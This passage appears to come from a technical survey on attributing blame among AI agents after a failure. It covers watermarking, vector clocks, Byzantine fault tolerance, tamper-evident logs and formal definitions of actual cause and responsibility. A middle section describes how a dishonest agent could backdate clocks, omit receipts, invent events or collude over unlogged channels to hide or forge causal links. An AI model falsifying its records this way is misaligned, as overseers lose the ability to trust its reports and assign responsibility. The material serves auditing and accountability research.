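Links inside a program are even harder to recover. The log may show that an agent's program read 30 files and then wrote one, but not which of the 30 the model used. As with the browser that had 225 possible sources for a trojan, each read is only a possible influence on the write. Recording the model's input at each call would reduce the number of possible influences.

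### Signals in the text itself

Sometimes the only evidence left is the text itself, because someone has copied an agent's answer into an email or the logs are gone. *When Only the Final Text Survives* presents a way to embed evidence of authorship in the wording, but it works only if the agents' operators set it up before the text is written.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from scores for every possible next token. The method gives each agent a secret key, which the agent's software uses to raise some scores slightly and lower others. Which scores it raises or lowers also depends on the tokens just before. The changes are too small to noticeably affect the quality of the text. In tests on arithmetic and school mathematics with a small Llama model, accuracy did not change significantly.

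An auditor who holds every agent's key can later check the text against each one. The auditor's software scores how well each token fits each agent's pattern, then averages the scores over a sliding window because a single token is weak evidence. The software marks a boundary between two authors where the best-fitting agent changes.

In conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which had only the text, assigned fewer than 33% correctly. Two older watermarking schemes that the researchers adapted to the same task are a fairer comparison, and they reached between 74% and 84%.

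In another test, a model had to pick the agent responsible for a failure from a transcript of the run. With the agents' names in place, accuracy was between 33% and 54%, depending on the procedure. Removing the names cut it to 4% or less, and restoring them from the hidden signals raised it to between 22% and 24%.

The method infers a probable author rather than recovering a recorded link. Nian, Cao and colleagues also caution that the order of passages in a document need not match the order in which the agents communicated. Heavy rewriting erodes the signal, and the method assumes cooperative agents, so it doesn't protect against an agent that suppresses or forges a signal.

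Watermarking would have helped little in the outage, because a one-word "pass" and a single wrong number are too short to average over. It would be more useful if Researcher had written a page of instructions and Deployer had copied a paragraph word for word. The copy should still match Researcher's key, because the score depends on the tokens and not on which agent produced them last. A match would be good evidence that Researcher's text had reached Deployer, but it would not show the route. If Deployer had paraphrased the instructions, the paragraph would match Deployer's key, and the watermark would not link it to Researcher.

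## Agents that hide or forge causal records

Watermarks, trace identifiers and version numbers all rely on software to report accurately what happened. A bug, an intruder or an operator who wants to hide something may cause an agent's software to report something false. Distributed systems researchers call a process Byzantine if it may deviate from its protocol in any way, including by misreporting its own history. Reiter and Gong (1993), in *Preventing denial and forgery of causal relationships in distributed systems*, divided attacks on the causal record into denial, which hides a real link, and forgery, which adds a false one.

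### Four ways to falsify a record

Suppose that in the outage Researcher had also warned Tester that the settings had changed, and Tester had received the warning after running the test but before sending the "pass". An accurate record would put the warning in the causal past of the "pass", and people would ask why Tester hadn't rerun the test.

A Byzantine Tester could leave the receipt out of its log. Researcher's log would still show that the message was sent, but that is weak evidence that Tester received it, because networks delay and lose messages.

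Tester could also report both events in the wrong order, with the "pass" before the warning. This is harder to detect because every message in the record still has a sender and a recipient, and no other agent observed the order of the two events at Tester.

Either way, Tester has to attach a false vector clock to the "pass". The accurate clock would be (2,3,4,0), which includes three events by Researcher. Tester instead attaches (2,0,3,0), the clock it would have had without the warning. *Security and Privacy for Partial Order Time* (Smith and Tygar, 1994) calls this backdating. In its example, a broker receives a client's large order, buys for himself before filling it, and attaches an old clock so that his purchase doesn't appear to follow the client's request.

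Tester could also invent an event, such as a message from Planner telling it not to repeat the test. The record would then contain a false link from Planner to the "pass". Or Tester could inflate Researcher's entry in its own vector clock to 1,000. Deployer would copy that number, because merging two clocks keeps the larger value of each entry, and then pass it on to other agents. Hundreds of Researcher's later events would appear to happen before whatever Deployer did next. Smith and Tygar note that rejecting sudden jumps doesn't solve this, because a Byzantine process can raise the number gradually. An honest process that passes it on may then get the blame.

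The remaining method requires two agents to collude. Researcher could use a channel that neither agent reports to tell Deployer to skip a check. The other agents' logs would be accurate but contain no trace of the exchange.

Events that involve only one agent are the easiest to falsify. Misra and Kshemkalyani proved that no method can prevent a Byzantine process from hiding or inventing an internal event, since there may be no other evidence of it. For example, nobody else can confirm that Tester tested the settings if it only reasoned about the text in its context, but if it used a separate test server, that server may have a record.

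### Why some links cannot be recovered

Misra and Kshemkalyani studied asynchronous systems, where messages can take arbitrarily long and processes can run arbitrarily slowly. An honest process uses everyone's reports to work out which events happened before one of its own, and it must be right about every event. They proved that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee this if even one process is Byzantine, whether messages go to one recipient, a group or everyone.

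Suppose a causal chain passes through Tester, which receives one message and later sends another. If Tester omits the receipt or reports it after the sending, the reports no longer show the chain, and the link is missed. Honest agents would have produced the same reports if the first message had arrived after Tester sent the second, so no analysis of the reports can distinguish the two cases.

Knowing which agent is Byzantine doesn't help. If investigators know that Tester's reports are unreliable and find no link from the warning to the "pass", they still can't tell whether Tester hid the link or it never existed. If they assume Tester hid it, they will sometimes create a false link.

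Misra and Kshemkalyani show that the causal order can be recovered even in an asynchronous system if processes may crash but never send false information. Each message can carry its sender's history, so a surviving process has a record of every event that affected it, including events at processes that later crashed.

They also connect the problem to consensus, in which processes start with their own values and must all settle on one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one process may crash. The connection is a proof by contradiction:

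1. Suppose some algorithm always recovered the true order of events. It would have to separate true reports from false ones, and so would have to identify the Byzantine processes.
2. Every honest process could then obtain the same list of honest processes and pick the one with the lowest number.
3. That process broadcasts 0 if all honest processes started with 0, and 1 if they all started with 1. If their values differ, it broadcasts the output of the causality algorithm, which is also 0 or 1.
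4. The honest processes all adopt the broadcast value. They have reached consensus, which is impossible, so the algorithm cannot exist.

Most of the reasoning depends on Step 1, which the paper argues for in words, without constructing the list. But the result about missed links doesn't depend on Step 1, because the argument about Tester's two events is enough to establish it.

### What signatures change

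A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a secret key approved a piece of data and that nobody has changed it since. In an earlier scheme by Smith and Tygar, each process signs its own entry in the vector clock. Tester could no longer write 1,000 in Researcher's entry, because it wouldn't have Researcher's signature on that number. But it could still backdate the "pass" by attaching an old entry with its valid signature.

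Misra and Kshemkalyani worked out which errors remain possible in asynchronous systems, with and without cryptography:

| Who receives each message | Errors without cryptography | Errors with cryptography |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| One process | False links and missed links | Missed links |
| A group | False links and missed links | Missed links |
| Everyone | Missed links | Missed links |

Where the table lists only missed links, the result holds only if fewer than a third of the processes are Byzantine. The processes must also use a reliable broadcast protocol, which ensures that if one honest process receives a message, every honest process eventually does. For private messages, the sender broadcasts an encrypted copy that only the intended recipients can read. If Tester claims to have received a message from Planner, the others ignore the claim unless they have an encrypted copy of that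 message addressed to Tester.

The results for private messages have another limitation. The other agents can confirm that Planner sent Tester a message, but not that its content was meaningful. A Byzantine Planner could encrypt nonsense with the wrong key, and a Byzantine Tester could then claim to have acted on it. If the content matters, as it usually does when people assign blame, this counts as a false causal link that even cryptography can't prevent.

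Missed links remain in every row, because nobody can check a signature on an event that an agent never reported. Attaching a fingerprint of the sender's entire reported history to each message doesn't help, since a fingerprint computed from a false history will match that history. A group of Byzantine processes can agree on an invented history and compute matching fingerprints for it. The honest processes can expose the invented history if they are in the majority, but they still can't detect events that the group left out or put in the wrong order.

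### Paths through honest agents

An algorithm can detect a causal link between two events if at least one causal path between them runs only through honest processes. Those processes report their parts of the path accurately, and nobody else can remove their reports. This works without cryptography for messages to one recipient or to everyone, but reliable messages to groups require it.

However, nobody can know whether a given path is honest without knowing which processes are Byzantine. Misra and Kshemkalyani themselves call this result "of questionable practical use". *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion using the logic of knowledge. It replaces knowledge of an event with a weaker state called "hope", which is close to belief on the assumption that the relevant agents are correct. Even hope requires a chain of messages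 in which every agent was still correct when it sent its message.

The result gives designers a reason to provide several paths. A Byzantine Tester can break the link between Researcher and Deployer if Researcher's warning travels only through Tester, but it can't remove the second path created when Researcher also sends the warning directly to Deployer.

### Systems with deadlines

A system is synchronous if message delays and differences in process speed have known limits. For such systems, *Detecting causality in the presence of Byzantine processes* (Misra and Kshemkalyani, 2024) gives two algorithms that avoid both false and missed causal links.

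One algorithm tolerates t Byzantine copies of each process by running 3t + 1 copies and counting an event only if at least t + 1 of them report it identically. With t = 1, Tester would have four copies, and if one omitted the warning, the other three would still report it. Secret exchanges between Byzantine copies don't count as events because too few copies report them. The algorithm also works in systems that meet their deadlines only some of the time.

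The overhead is high, since four agents become 16 processes and each message between two agents becomes 16 messages between copies. A bigger obstacle for AI agents is that honest copies must produce the same output from the same input, and copies of a language model may word the same message differently. The copies also share the same weights and receive the same text, so a misleading passage may make more than t of them wrong at once.

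The other algorithm avoids copies by working in rounds. If at most f processes are Byzantine, the processes take f + 1 rounds to agree on which encrypted messages were sent, and one more to release the pieces of the key that recipients need to read them. Without the encryption, a Byzantine process could read a message early, send an answer in the same round and then claim to have written it independently. In an auction, it could see a rival's bid and still register its own first.

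This version tolerates any number of Byzantine processes as long as at least two processes are honest. It needs a trusted party to distribute the keys, and it covers only messages, not internal events. It also assumes that no process communicates outside the algorithm. If colluding processes do, the algorithm can again miss real causal links, but it still does not report false ones.

Rounds would be slow if each had to last as long as an agent's longest period of reasoning. The software that delivers the messages could take part in the rounds in the model's place, but then the guarantee would depend on that software following the protocol.

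### Why an absent link clears nobody

Suppose Tester's signed log puts the warning before the "pass", and Researcher has a signed acknowledgement that matches that log. This is evidence against Tester, because Tester can no longer claim that the warning arrived later. But the records don't prove that the warning influenced Tester or that Tester is responsible for the outage.

If the record contains no such link, Tester may have received the warning too late, never received it, or received it in time and hidden that fact, so the missing link doesn't clear Tester. Researcher also can't prove that the warning arrived, even if it sent it in time.

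Concurrent vector clocks rule out influence between two events only if the record is accurate and complete. They are much weaker evidence if the agents produced the clocks themselves and could have falsified them. To cite a missing link in an agent's defence, an investigator needs a separate reason to believe that the record covers every path influence could have taken.

An unverified causal link isn't reliable evidence, because an agent may have created it to shift blame. Smith and Tygar describe an insider who leaks an announcement to a trader before publishing it and attaches a future clock value to the leaked message. The trader acts on the leak, but her order appears to follow the public announcement. The scheme doesn't require her cooperation, and the insider may be setting her up to share the blame.

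*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) finds the same asymmetry in checking a claim that an agent stayed within its permissions. An auditor who has the full list of permissions can disprove the claim with one authenticated action that falls outside them. But signatures on the entries that the audited party submits can't confirm the claim, because the party may have left out a forbidden action.

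### Protecting the log

The usual protection against later changes to a log is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. Each log entry's fingerprint covers both the entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing an entry changes its fingerprint and all later ones. An outsider must hold a copy of a recent fingerprint, because otherwise the log's owner could change an entry and recompute the rest of the chain.

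A hash chain preserves whatever the software recorded, even if that record is incomplete or false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. The hash chain kept by an agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

Even when an agent can't reach its log, the company that runs the agent may still control it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes a design for recording agents' messages and human approvals, points out that anyone relying on such a log must trust its operator. The design therefore stores hashes of the records on a blockchain. These can prove that a record existed when its hash was stored and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the company submitted every record.

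Receipts signed by both sides protect against some omissions. When Tester receives the warning, it has to return a signed acknowledgement that commits it to a log entry recording the warning's arrival. Researcher can then prove that Tester logged the warning, and Tester can't log a message from Researcher without Researcher's signature. Two colluding agents can still skip receipts, or sign them for messages they never exchanged.

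*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) applies the idea to calls from agents to outside services. The service signs a receipt for what it observed, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. The owner can then reconstruct the calls without trusting the agent or the company that operates it. In the outage, the file store could have signed a receipt showing that Deployer read version 8 of the settings. The method only covers services that issue receipts, and a service that was helping the agent could withhold one.

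### Recorders that agents cannot bypass

Smith and Tygar proposed attaching a small tamper-resistant computer, called a secure coprocessor, to each process. Every message must pass through the coprocessor, which keeps the vector clock and encrypts outgoing messages together with their clocks. A recipient can't read a message until its own coprocessor has decrypted it and updated the clock, so the recipient can't read a message and then pretend it never arrived. If a process withholds an outgoing message, its coprocessor can keep resending it until an acknowledgement arrives.

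If the coprocessors and the cryptography are secure, every link that the clocks show is real. The clocks also show any link that has a path on which every message has an honest sender or receiver. A lone Byzantine Tester between Researcher and Deployer therefore can't hide the link between them. Two neighbouring Byzantine processes can hide a link only by communicating outside the coprocessors. If no such channel exists, the clocks show every link.

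Encrypted clocks also protect privacy. An ordinary vector clock can reveal which other processes a process has communicated with. Smith and Tygar give the example of a manager who uses one to identify a whistleblower.

A later design, *A Verifiable Logical Clock for P2P Networks* (2024), uses a component called a validator to enforce correct clocks. Misra and Kshemkalyani object that a fully trusted validator avoids the impossibility result only by assuming that part of the system is not Byzantine.

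The theoretical point is right, but the assumption may be reasonable for AI agents. The ordinary software that carries out a model's tool calls can log each message before placing it in the model's context. This log is fairly safe from the model if the agent's tools can't reach the log or the logging software. A transcript that the agent can write to is much weaker evidence, as the faked tool calls in the Hugging Face attack show. Logging this way doesn't protect against a dishonest operator, who controls the software and the log.

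### PeerReview

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, combined several of these defences in a system for computers that don't trust one another. Each computer, or node, has a few other nodes as witnesses, and the system works as follows:

1. Each node keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives and of its other inputs and outputs.
2. Each message and acknowledgement carries a signed fingerprint of the sender's log, which commits the sender to everything in the log so far.
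3. Nodes forward the fingerprints they receive to the sender's witnesses, who check that they all belong to one chain. This catches a node that shows different logs to different people.
4. The witnesses regularly fetch the node's log, feed the recorded inputs into a reference copy of its software and compare the results with the recorded outputs. A difference proves that the node deviated from its software.

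A node "exposes" another when it has proof of misbehaviour, and "suspects" another that hasn't answered a message or a request for its log. A suspected node can clear itself by answering. The system's guarantee has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If a node never acknowledges a message from a correct node, every correct node eventually suspects it forever. If a node breaks the protocol by sending a message m that causally affects a correct node, every correct node eventually exposes, or suspects forever, at least one faulty accomplice with respect to m. Accomplices are nodes that send messages caused by m.
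- **Accuracy.** No correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects one forever.

The guarantee depends on six assumptions. Nodes must be deterministic, so the same starting state and inputs always give the same outputs. Messages between correct nodes must eventually arrive if the sender keeps resending them. The hash function must be secure, signing keys must belong to fixed identities, and nodes must have reference copies of one another's software. Each node or at least one of its witnesses must be correct.

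This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because the system doesn't try to recover every causal link. Two colluding nodes can exchange messages undetected as long as the exchange doesn't change what correct nodes observe. Haeberlen and colleagues argue that such faults hardly matter in practice, because the colluding nodes then behave as if they were correct.

Undetected errors in the logged order of events can matter a great deal for blame. Suppose Tester's software reads the warning, sends the "pass", and only then logs and acknowledges the warning. If Tester would have sent the same "pass" without the warning, the replay will match the log and the witnesses will find no fault. But people would judge Tester differently if they knew it had read the warning before sending the "pass".

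In one of Haeberlen and colleagues' experiments, three nodes of a shared email system tried to hide a stored item by replying that it didn't exist. The detection system exposed them after their first false reply. With two witnesses checking each node, however, a file server could handle only about a third as many requests. Postponing the checks to quiet periods restored nearly all of its capacity during short bursts. Guaranteed detection is practical for up to hundreds of nodes, and accepting a small chance of missing a fault allows much larger systems.

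### Replaying a language model

Language models usually pick each token at random, weighted by its score, so a witness that reran Researcher's model could get a different setting even if Researcher had logged everything honestly. Treating any difference as proof of misbehaviour would expose honest agents and break the accuracy guarantee.

Haeberlen and colleagues met simpler forms of this problem. They recorded the seeds of random-number generators, and suggested recording the times of events and the order in which parallel jobs finished. For an AI agent, the log would need at least:

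- the exact version of the model and the full text in its context at each call, including any summaries
- the sampling settings and the random seed
- every message and tool result, in the order in which it entered the context
- the software and hardware that ran the model, and how they grouped its requests with others

The last item matters because small differences in arithmetic can sometimes change the scores enough to select a different token, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ. A witness that couldn't reproduce the calculation exactly could check whether the logged tokens were plausible choices, but it could then only estimate the probability of misbehaviour, not prove it.

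An easier option is to record the model's output as an outside input and replay only the surrounding software. PeerReview lets designers choose which parts of a system to check by replay. Witnesses could then catch software that altered a tool call after the model wrote it. They couldn't catch an operator who replaced the model's output with invented text before logging it, because replay doesn't verify outside inputs. If another company runs the model, it could sign each input together with its output, so that the operator couldn't change either undetected.

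Witnesses also need to see what they are checking. Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving out parts of a system that handle private information, but an agent's context often contains a lot of it.

Even an exact replay can confirm only that an AI agent's model produced an output from the logged context, not that writing the output was acceptable, because the reference copy is the model itself. If the witnesses ran Researcher's model on the logged context and got the same wrong setting, PeerReview would classify Researcher as correct.

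## From order of events to causal responsibility

Suppose every log is accurate and complete, including the reads-from links, and the logs show that Researcher's write is in the causal past of the deployment. Concluding that Researcher caused the outage still takes several more steps.

### Being in the causal past is not enough

Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A chain of recorded events leads from Researcher's write to the deployment.
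2. So some of what Researcher wrote reached Deployer.
3. So the write changed what Deployer did.
4. So without the write, there would have been no outage.
5. So the write caused the outage.

All five statements are true of Researcher's write, but the same reasoning fails for other events. Planner's instructions to Tester are also in the causal past of the deployment, but none of their wording reached Deployer. Information can also reach an agent without changing what it does. If Researcher had added a comment to the file, Deployer would have read it and deployed the same settings. A comment asking Deployer to wait five minutes would have changed what Deployer did, but only delayed the outage. *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) calls Lamport's notion of causality much coarser than actual cause.

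The causal past also leaves out what agents failed to do, because an omission isn't an event and so doesn't appear in a happens-before graph. But an omission can still be a cause. Planner never told Tester to wait for Researcher. If it had, Tester would have tested the wrong setting and presumably caught the mistake.

### The but-for test

The fourth statement in the argument is the but-for test, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes as the standard test in law. An act is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Four events from the outage show how the test works:

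| Event removed | What would have happened instead |
| :-- | :-- |
| p1, Planner's task for Researcher | Researcher writes nothing, and Deployer deploys the old settings |
| p2, Planner's task for Tester | Tester sends no "pass", and Deployer deploys nothing |
| r2, Researcher's wrong setting | Deployer deploys the old settings |
| t3, Tester's "pass" | Deployer deploys nothing |

The service stays up in every row, so all four events pass the test, as would the company's decision to run the agents. Halpern proved that a single act that passes the test is also a cause under the more elaborate definitions discussed below, so these are real causes. But there are too many of them for the test to single anyone out.

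No log contains the right-hand column. It depends on the assumptions that the old settings worked, that Deployer never deploys without a "pass", and that no other agent would have stepped in. Rerunning the agents can check some of these assumptions. The result also depends on what replaces the event. If Tester's message were replaced with "pass, version 7" rather than with no message, Deployer might compare versions or might deploy anyway. The usual formal test requires only that some alternative would have prevented the outcome, which is an easy condition to meet.

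### The overwritten write

Suppose the company had a second Researcher, which made the same mistake and saved the wrong setting as version 8 of the file. The original Researcher, without opening version 8, saved the same wrong setting as version 9. Deployer read version 9 a moment later.

Neither write passes the but-for test, although a wrong setting brought the service down. Without the original Researcher's write, Deployer would have read version 8, and the service would have gone down anyway. Without the second Researcher's write, Deployer would still have read version 9.

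Philosophers call this pre-emption. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Billy's throw was also on target, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown, yet nearly everyone says that Suzy broke it.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 that handles such cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern's modified version of 2015 is simpler and stricter. Under it, an act (or a set of acts) is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

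1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other facts, possibly empty, such that if those facts stay as they actually were and the act changes, the outcome does not occur.
3. No smaller part of the set of acts meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is the central one, and in symbols it is (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. M is a set of equations describing how the system works, and u is the background situation. X is the act, x′ is the alternative to it, W is the set of facts held fixed, w is their actual values, and φ is the outcome. If W is empty, the condition is the but-for test.

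To apply it to the two Researchers, let R = 1 if the original Researcher writes the wrong setting, and S = 1 if the second one does. Let Lᵣ = 1 if a reads-from link runs from the original Researcher's write to Deployer's read, let Lₛ = 1 if one runs from the second Researcher's write, and let O = 1 if there is an outage. The equations are:

- Lᵣ = R, because the original Researcher saved last.
- Lₛ = 1 if S = 1 and Lᵣ = 0, because Deployer reads version 8 only if nobody has overwritten it.
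- O = 1 if Lᵣ = 1 or Lₛ = 1.

| Scenario | R | S | Lᵣ | Lₛ | O |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No write by the original Researcher | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with Lₛ held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No write by the second Researcher | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the actual run, Deployer did not read the second Researcher's version. With that fact held fixed, removing the original Researcher's write prevents the outage, so that write is an actual cause. The second Researcher's write is not a cause, because Deployer read version 9 and removing the second write does not prevent the outage, whichever facts are held at their actual values.

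Only Lᵣ and Lₛ distinguish the two agents. If the file store logged writes but not reads, the investigator could justify only a cruder model that treats the agents identically, in which an outage follows if either one writes the wrong setting. Under the modified definition, the two writes would then be parts of a single cause, and neither would be a cause on its own.

If the original Researcher had opened version 8 and copied its setting, the second Researcher's mistake would have been a but-for cause of the outage. The log would then contain one more reads-from link, recording that read.

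### Degrees of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing, which seems too blunt when many agents contribute. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that act. An act that is not a cause gets 0.

Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters have to switch before any one vote can change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, any one of the winner's six voters could change it alone, so each has a degree of 1. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people divide responsibility.

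The degrees don't have to add up to 1, so an event with a degree of 1 isn't necessarily solely responsible. In the original outage, the events p1, p2, r2 and t3 each get 1, since each is a but-for cause. Adding safeguards can also produce surprising, though perhaps reasonable, numbers. Suppose three Testers all pass the wrong setting. If Deployer needs only one "pass", two other Testers would have to change their results before any one Tester's result mattered, so each gets 1/3. If Deployer needs all three, any one Tester could have stopped the deployment, so each gets 1.

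With the second Researcher added, the cruder model gives each Researcher a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In the model with reads-from links, the original Researcher gets 1 and the second gets 0. Chockler and Halpern note that, in the equivalent rock-throwing case, Suzy gets a degree of 1 only if we consider a situation in which Billy throws, nothing is in the way, and his perfectly aimed rock still misses. If we rule out such situations as unreasonable, her degree drops to 1/2.

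### Blame and what the agent believed

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of "blame" separately, as the degree of responsibility it should have expected its act to have, given its beliefs beforehand. If one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet and none of them knows who, the one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

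Suppose Deployer thought there was a 2% chance that someone had put a wrong setting in the file since the test. If someone had, deploying would have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the outage. If not, the degree would be 0, because there would be no outage. Deployer's degree of blame is therefore 0.02. If Deployer had known that Tester had not tested the version Deployer had open, it might have put the chance at 30%, and its degree of blame for the same deployment would have been 0.3.

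Choosing between the two figures means deciding whose beliefs count. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor didn't know about the danger, her degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that she should have known and measured the patient's blood pressure, and relative to the beliefs she should have had, her blame is high. Legal theories differ on whether to use the beliefs a person had, those the person should have had, or those the person formed afterwards.

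An agent's causal past limits the beliefs it actually had. The Committer, for example, merged a patch before the failure report arrived, so it couldn't have taken the report into account. But the beliefs an agent should have had can depend on information outside its causal past. A lawyer can fault a doctor for not taking a blood pressure reading, even though the doctor never had that reading to act on.

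Transcripts rarely include probabilities, so an investigator would usually have to supply them. A degree of blame such as 0.3 is then a clear statement of an assumption rather than a measurement.

### Dividing a fixed total

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each agent a share of responsibility, and the shares add up to 100%, which is what people want when they have to split a bill. If the agents' behaviour is corrected one at a time, in random order, until the outage no longer happens, an agent's share is the probability that its correction is the one that prevents the outage.

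More generally, let v(S) be the improvement from correcting every agent in group S and leaving the rest alone. With n agents, agent i's share is the sum, over every group S that does not include i, of

|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Suppose any one of Planner, Tester and Deployer could have prevented the outage by acting correctly. So could Researcher in the original run, but with a second Researcher making the same mistake, both have to be correct. The shares are then:

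| Agent | Original outage | With a second Researcher |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Planner | 1/4 | 3/10 |
| Researcher | 1/4 | 1/20 |
| Second Researcher | – | 1/20 |
| Tester | 1/4 | 3/10 |
| Deployer | 1/4 | 3/10 |

The original Researcher's share falls from 25% to 5% because another agent made the same mistake. The two Researchers also get equal shares, although Deployer read only one of their versions. The calculation uses what would have happened if the agents had behaved differently and leaves out which write took effect.

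Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study the Shapley value as a way to divide blame for a team's poor average performance. It is the only method under which the shares add up to the total shortfall, agents that contribute equally to it get equal blame, and an agent's blame depends only on its own contributions and never falls when they grow. However, they found that an agent can receive more blame after switching to behaviour that improves the team's results, which is a poor incentive. The Banzhaf index, a similar measure that gives every group equal weight, can assign more blame than there is to share. If three monitors approve a bad action that any two refusals would have stopped, it gives each of them 1/2 of the blame, which adds up to 3/2.

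They also propose that an investigator with incomplete knowledge of how an agent behaves should assign it no more blame than someone with full knowledge would. They name this rule after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The drawback is that some blame goes unassigned.

### Blaming components from their logs

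In most investigations nobody has equations for the whole system, but there is a log of the failed run. Gössler and Le Métayer (2015), in *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems*, start from a single log and ask whether the failure would have happened if a given component had behaved correctly. Gössler and Aştefănoaei (2014) summarise the method in *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems*. It has two steps:

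1. Use happens-before to find everything that the component's errors could have affected, called the cone of influence.
2. Replace that part of the run with what the affected components could have done if the suspect had behaved correctly. If the failure disappears in every such replacement, blame the suspect's errors.

In the original outage, Researcher's error was writing the wrong setting. If the log includes the reads-from link, the cone contains that write, Deployer's read and the deployment. The investigator replaces all three with a correct write, a read of that write and a deployment of it, and the outage disappears. If the log is missing the link, the cone contains only the write, so the investigator replaces only that. Deployer's read and the deployment stay as they were, the outage remains, and the investigator wrongly concludes that Researcher's error didn't cause it.

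A cone that is too large also causes problems. Gössler and Aştefănoaei study systems in which timing matters, where treating the passage of time as a signal between all components would put almost everything in the cone. In their example, three processes may use a shared resource only in separate time slots. Two of them enter early, but only one of these overlaps with another process. Correcting only that process's entry time gives an impossible run, because the resource's log still records an entry at the old time. Their version therefore keeps, for each component, only the longest initial part of its log that could still have happened if the suspected component had behaved correctly. They tested it on models of a pacemaker and a chemical reactor.

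Besides the log, these methods need a specification of correct behaviour for every component and a precise definition of system failure. They also assume that the system can fail only if some component breaks its specification, which is doubtful for AI agents. In the run that Lyu and colleagues measured, a faulty copy survived although neither agent made an error according to its own instructions. A method that looks for broken specifications would find no component at fault there, though it might show that the specifications were inadequate.

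Logs also don't determine the order of concurrent events. In *Fault Ascription in Concurrent Systems*, Gössler and Stefani (2016) represent a run as the sets of events that can have happened by each point, rather than as a single sequence, and look for both necessary and sufficient causes. This suits the outage, whose ten events could have happened in many orders, and it allows for partial observations from different places. A later article, *Causality analysis and fault ascription in component-based systems* (2020), begins with formal requirements for any method of constructing an alternative run.

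Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, object to editing logs at all. A corrected component might interact with the others in ways the log never recorded, so they construct the alternative run from the programs instead. Doing this for an AI agent requires the model, its context and its tools.

### When agents choose and chance plays a part

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies teams in which each agent sees only part of the situation and outcomes are partly random. The analysis requires the rules of the environment, each agent's policy (how likely it is to take each action given its information), and the random draws that produced the run being analyzed.

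The random draws are hard to recover. Suppose Deployer checks file versions in half of all runs, whether or not Tester's message names a version. In the outage, the message named no version and Deployer didn't check. If an internal coin toss gives the same result for either message, Deployer wouldn't have checked even if the message had named a version. If a toss that means "don't check" for one message means "check" for the other, it would have checked. Both models predict checks in exactly half of all runs, so ordinary logs can't distinguish them, however many we collect. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume a class of models in which an agent changes its action only if the new circumstances favour the other action more than before. Under that assumption, Deployer still wouldn't have checked if the message had named a version.

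They also found cases where Halpern's modified definition gives strange results for agents that react to one another. A bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or his wine, and he chooses the water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold fixed that the poison went into the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no way to save him.

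Their own definition starts from a minimal set of actions that together pass the but-for test. It counts an action in the set as part of the cause only if, in the altered run, the agent would still have had the same information when choosing it. The other actions in the set are background conditions. Under this definition, the assassin's act is the only cause.

The choice of definition greatly affects the results. In simulations of a card game with 12 actions per run, most runs had at least 13 actual causes under the modified definition, counting combinations of actions. Correcting for what the researchers considered mistakes changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

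They also point out that Chockler and Halpern's measure creates a bad incentive. An assassin who poisons the water once, and would not have tried again, has a degree of responsibility of 1. One who would have tried again if the first attempt had not been made has a degree of only 1/2, because two actions would have to change. Applied to AI agents, the measure would reward persistence in doing harm. They remove this discount with a formula that does not count an agent's own backup actions in its favour.

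### Objections to the definitions

Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017), in *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, object that the verdict can depend on how the model is written. For example, a lamp might have three switches, each with three positions. The lamp is on whenever two switches share a position or, equivalently, whenever some position has no switch in it. If one switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, the lamp is on.

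If the model uses the first description, the switch at 1 is not a cause of the lamp being on. If it uses the second, with a variable for whether each position is empty, that switch is a cause, because moving it to 0 fills the empty position and the investigator may hold fixed the fact that position 1 was not empty. The two models give the same lamp state in every possible case, and Gössler and colleagues think they should also give the same causes.

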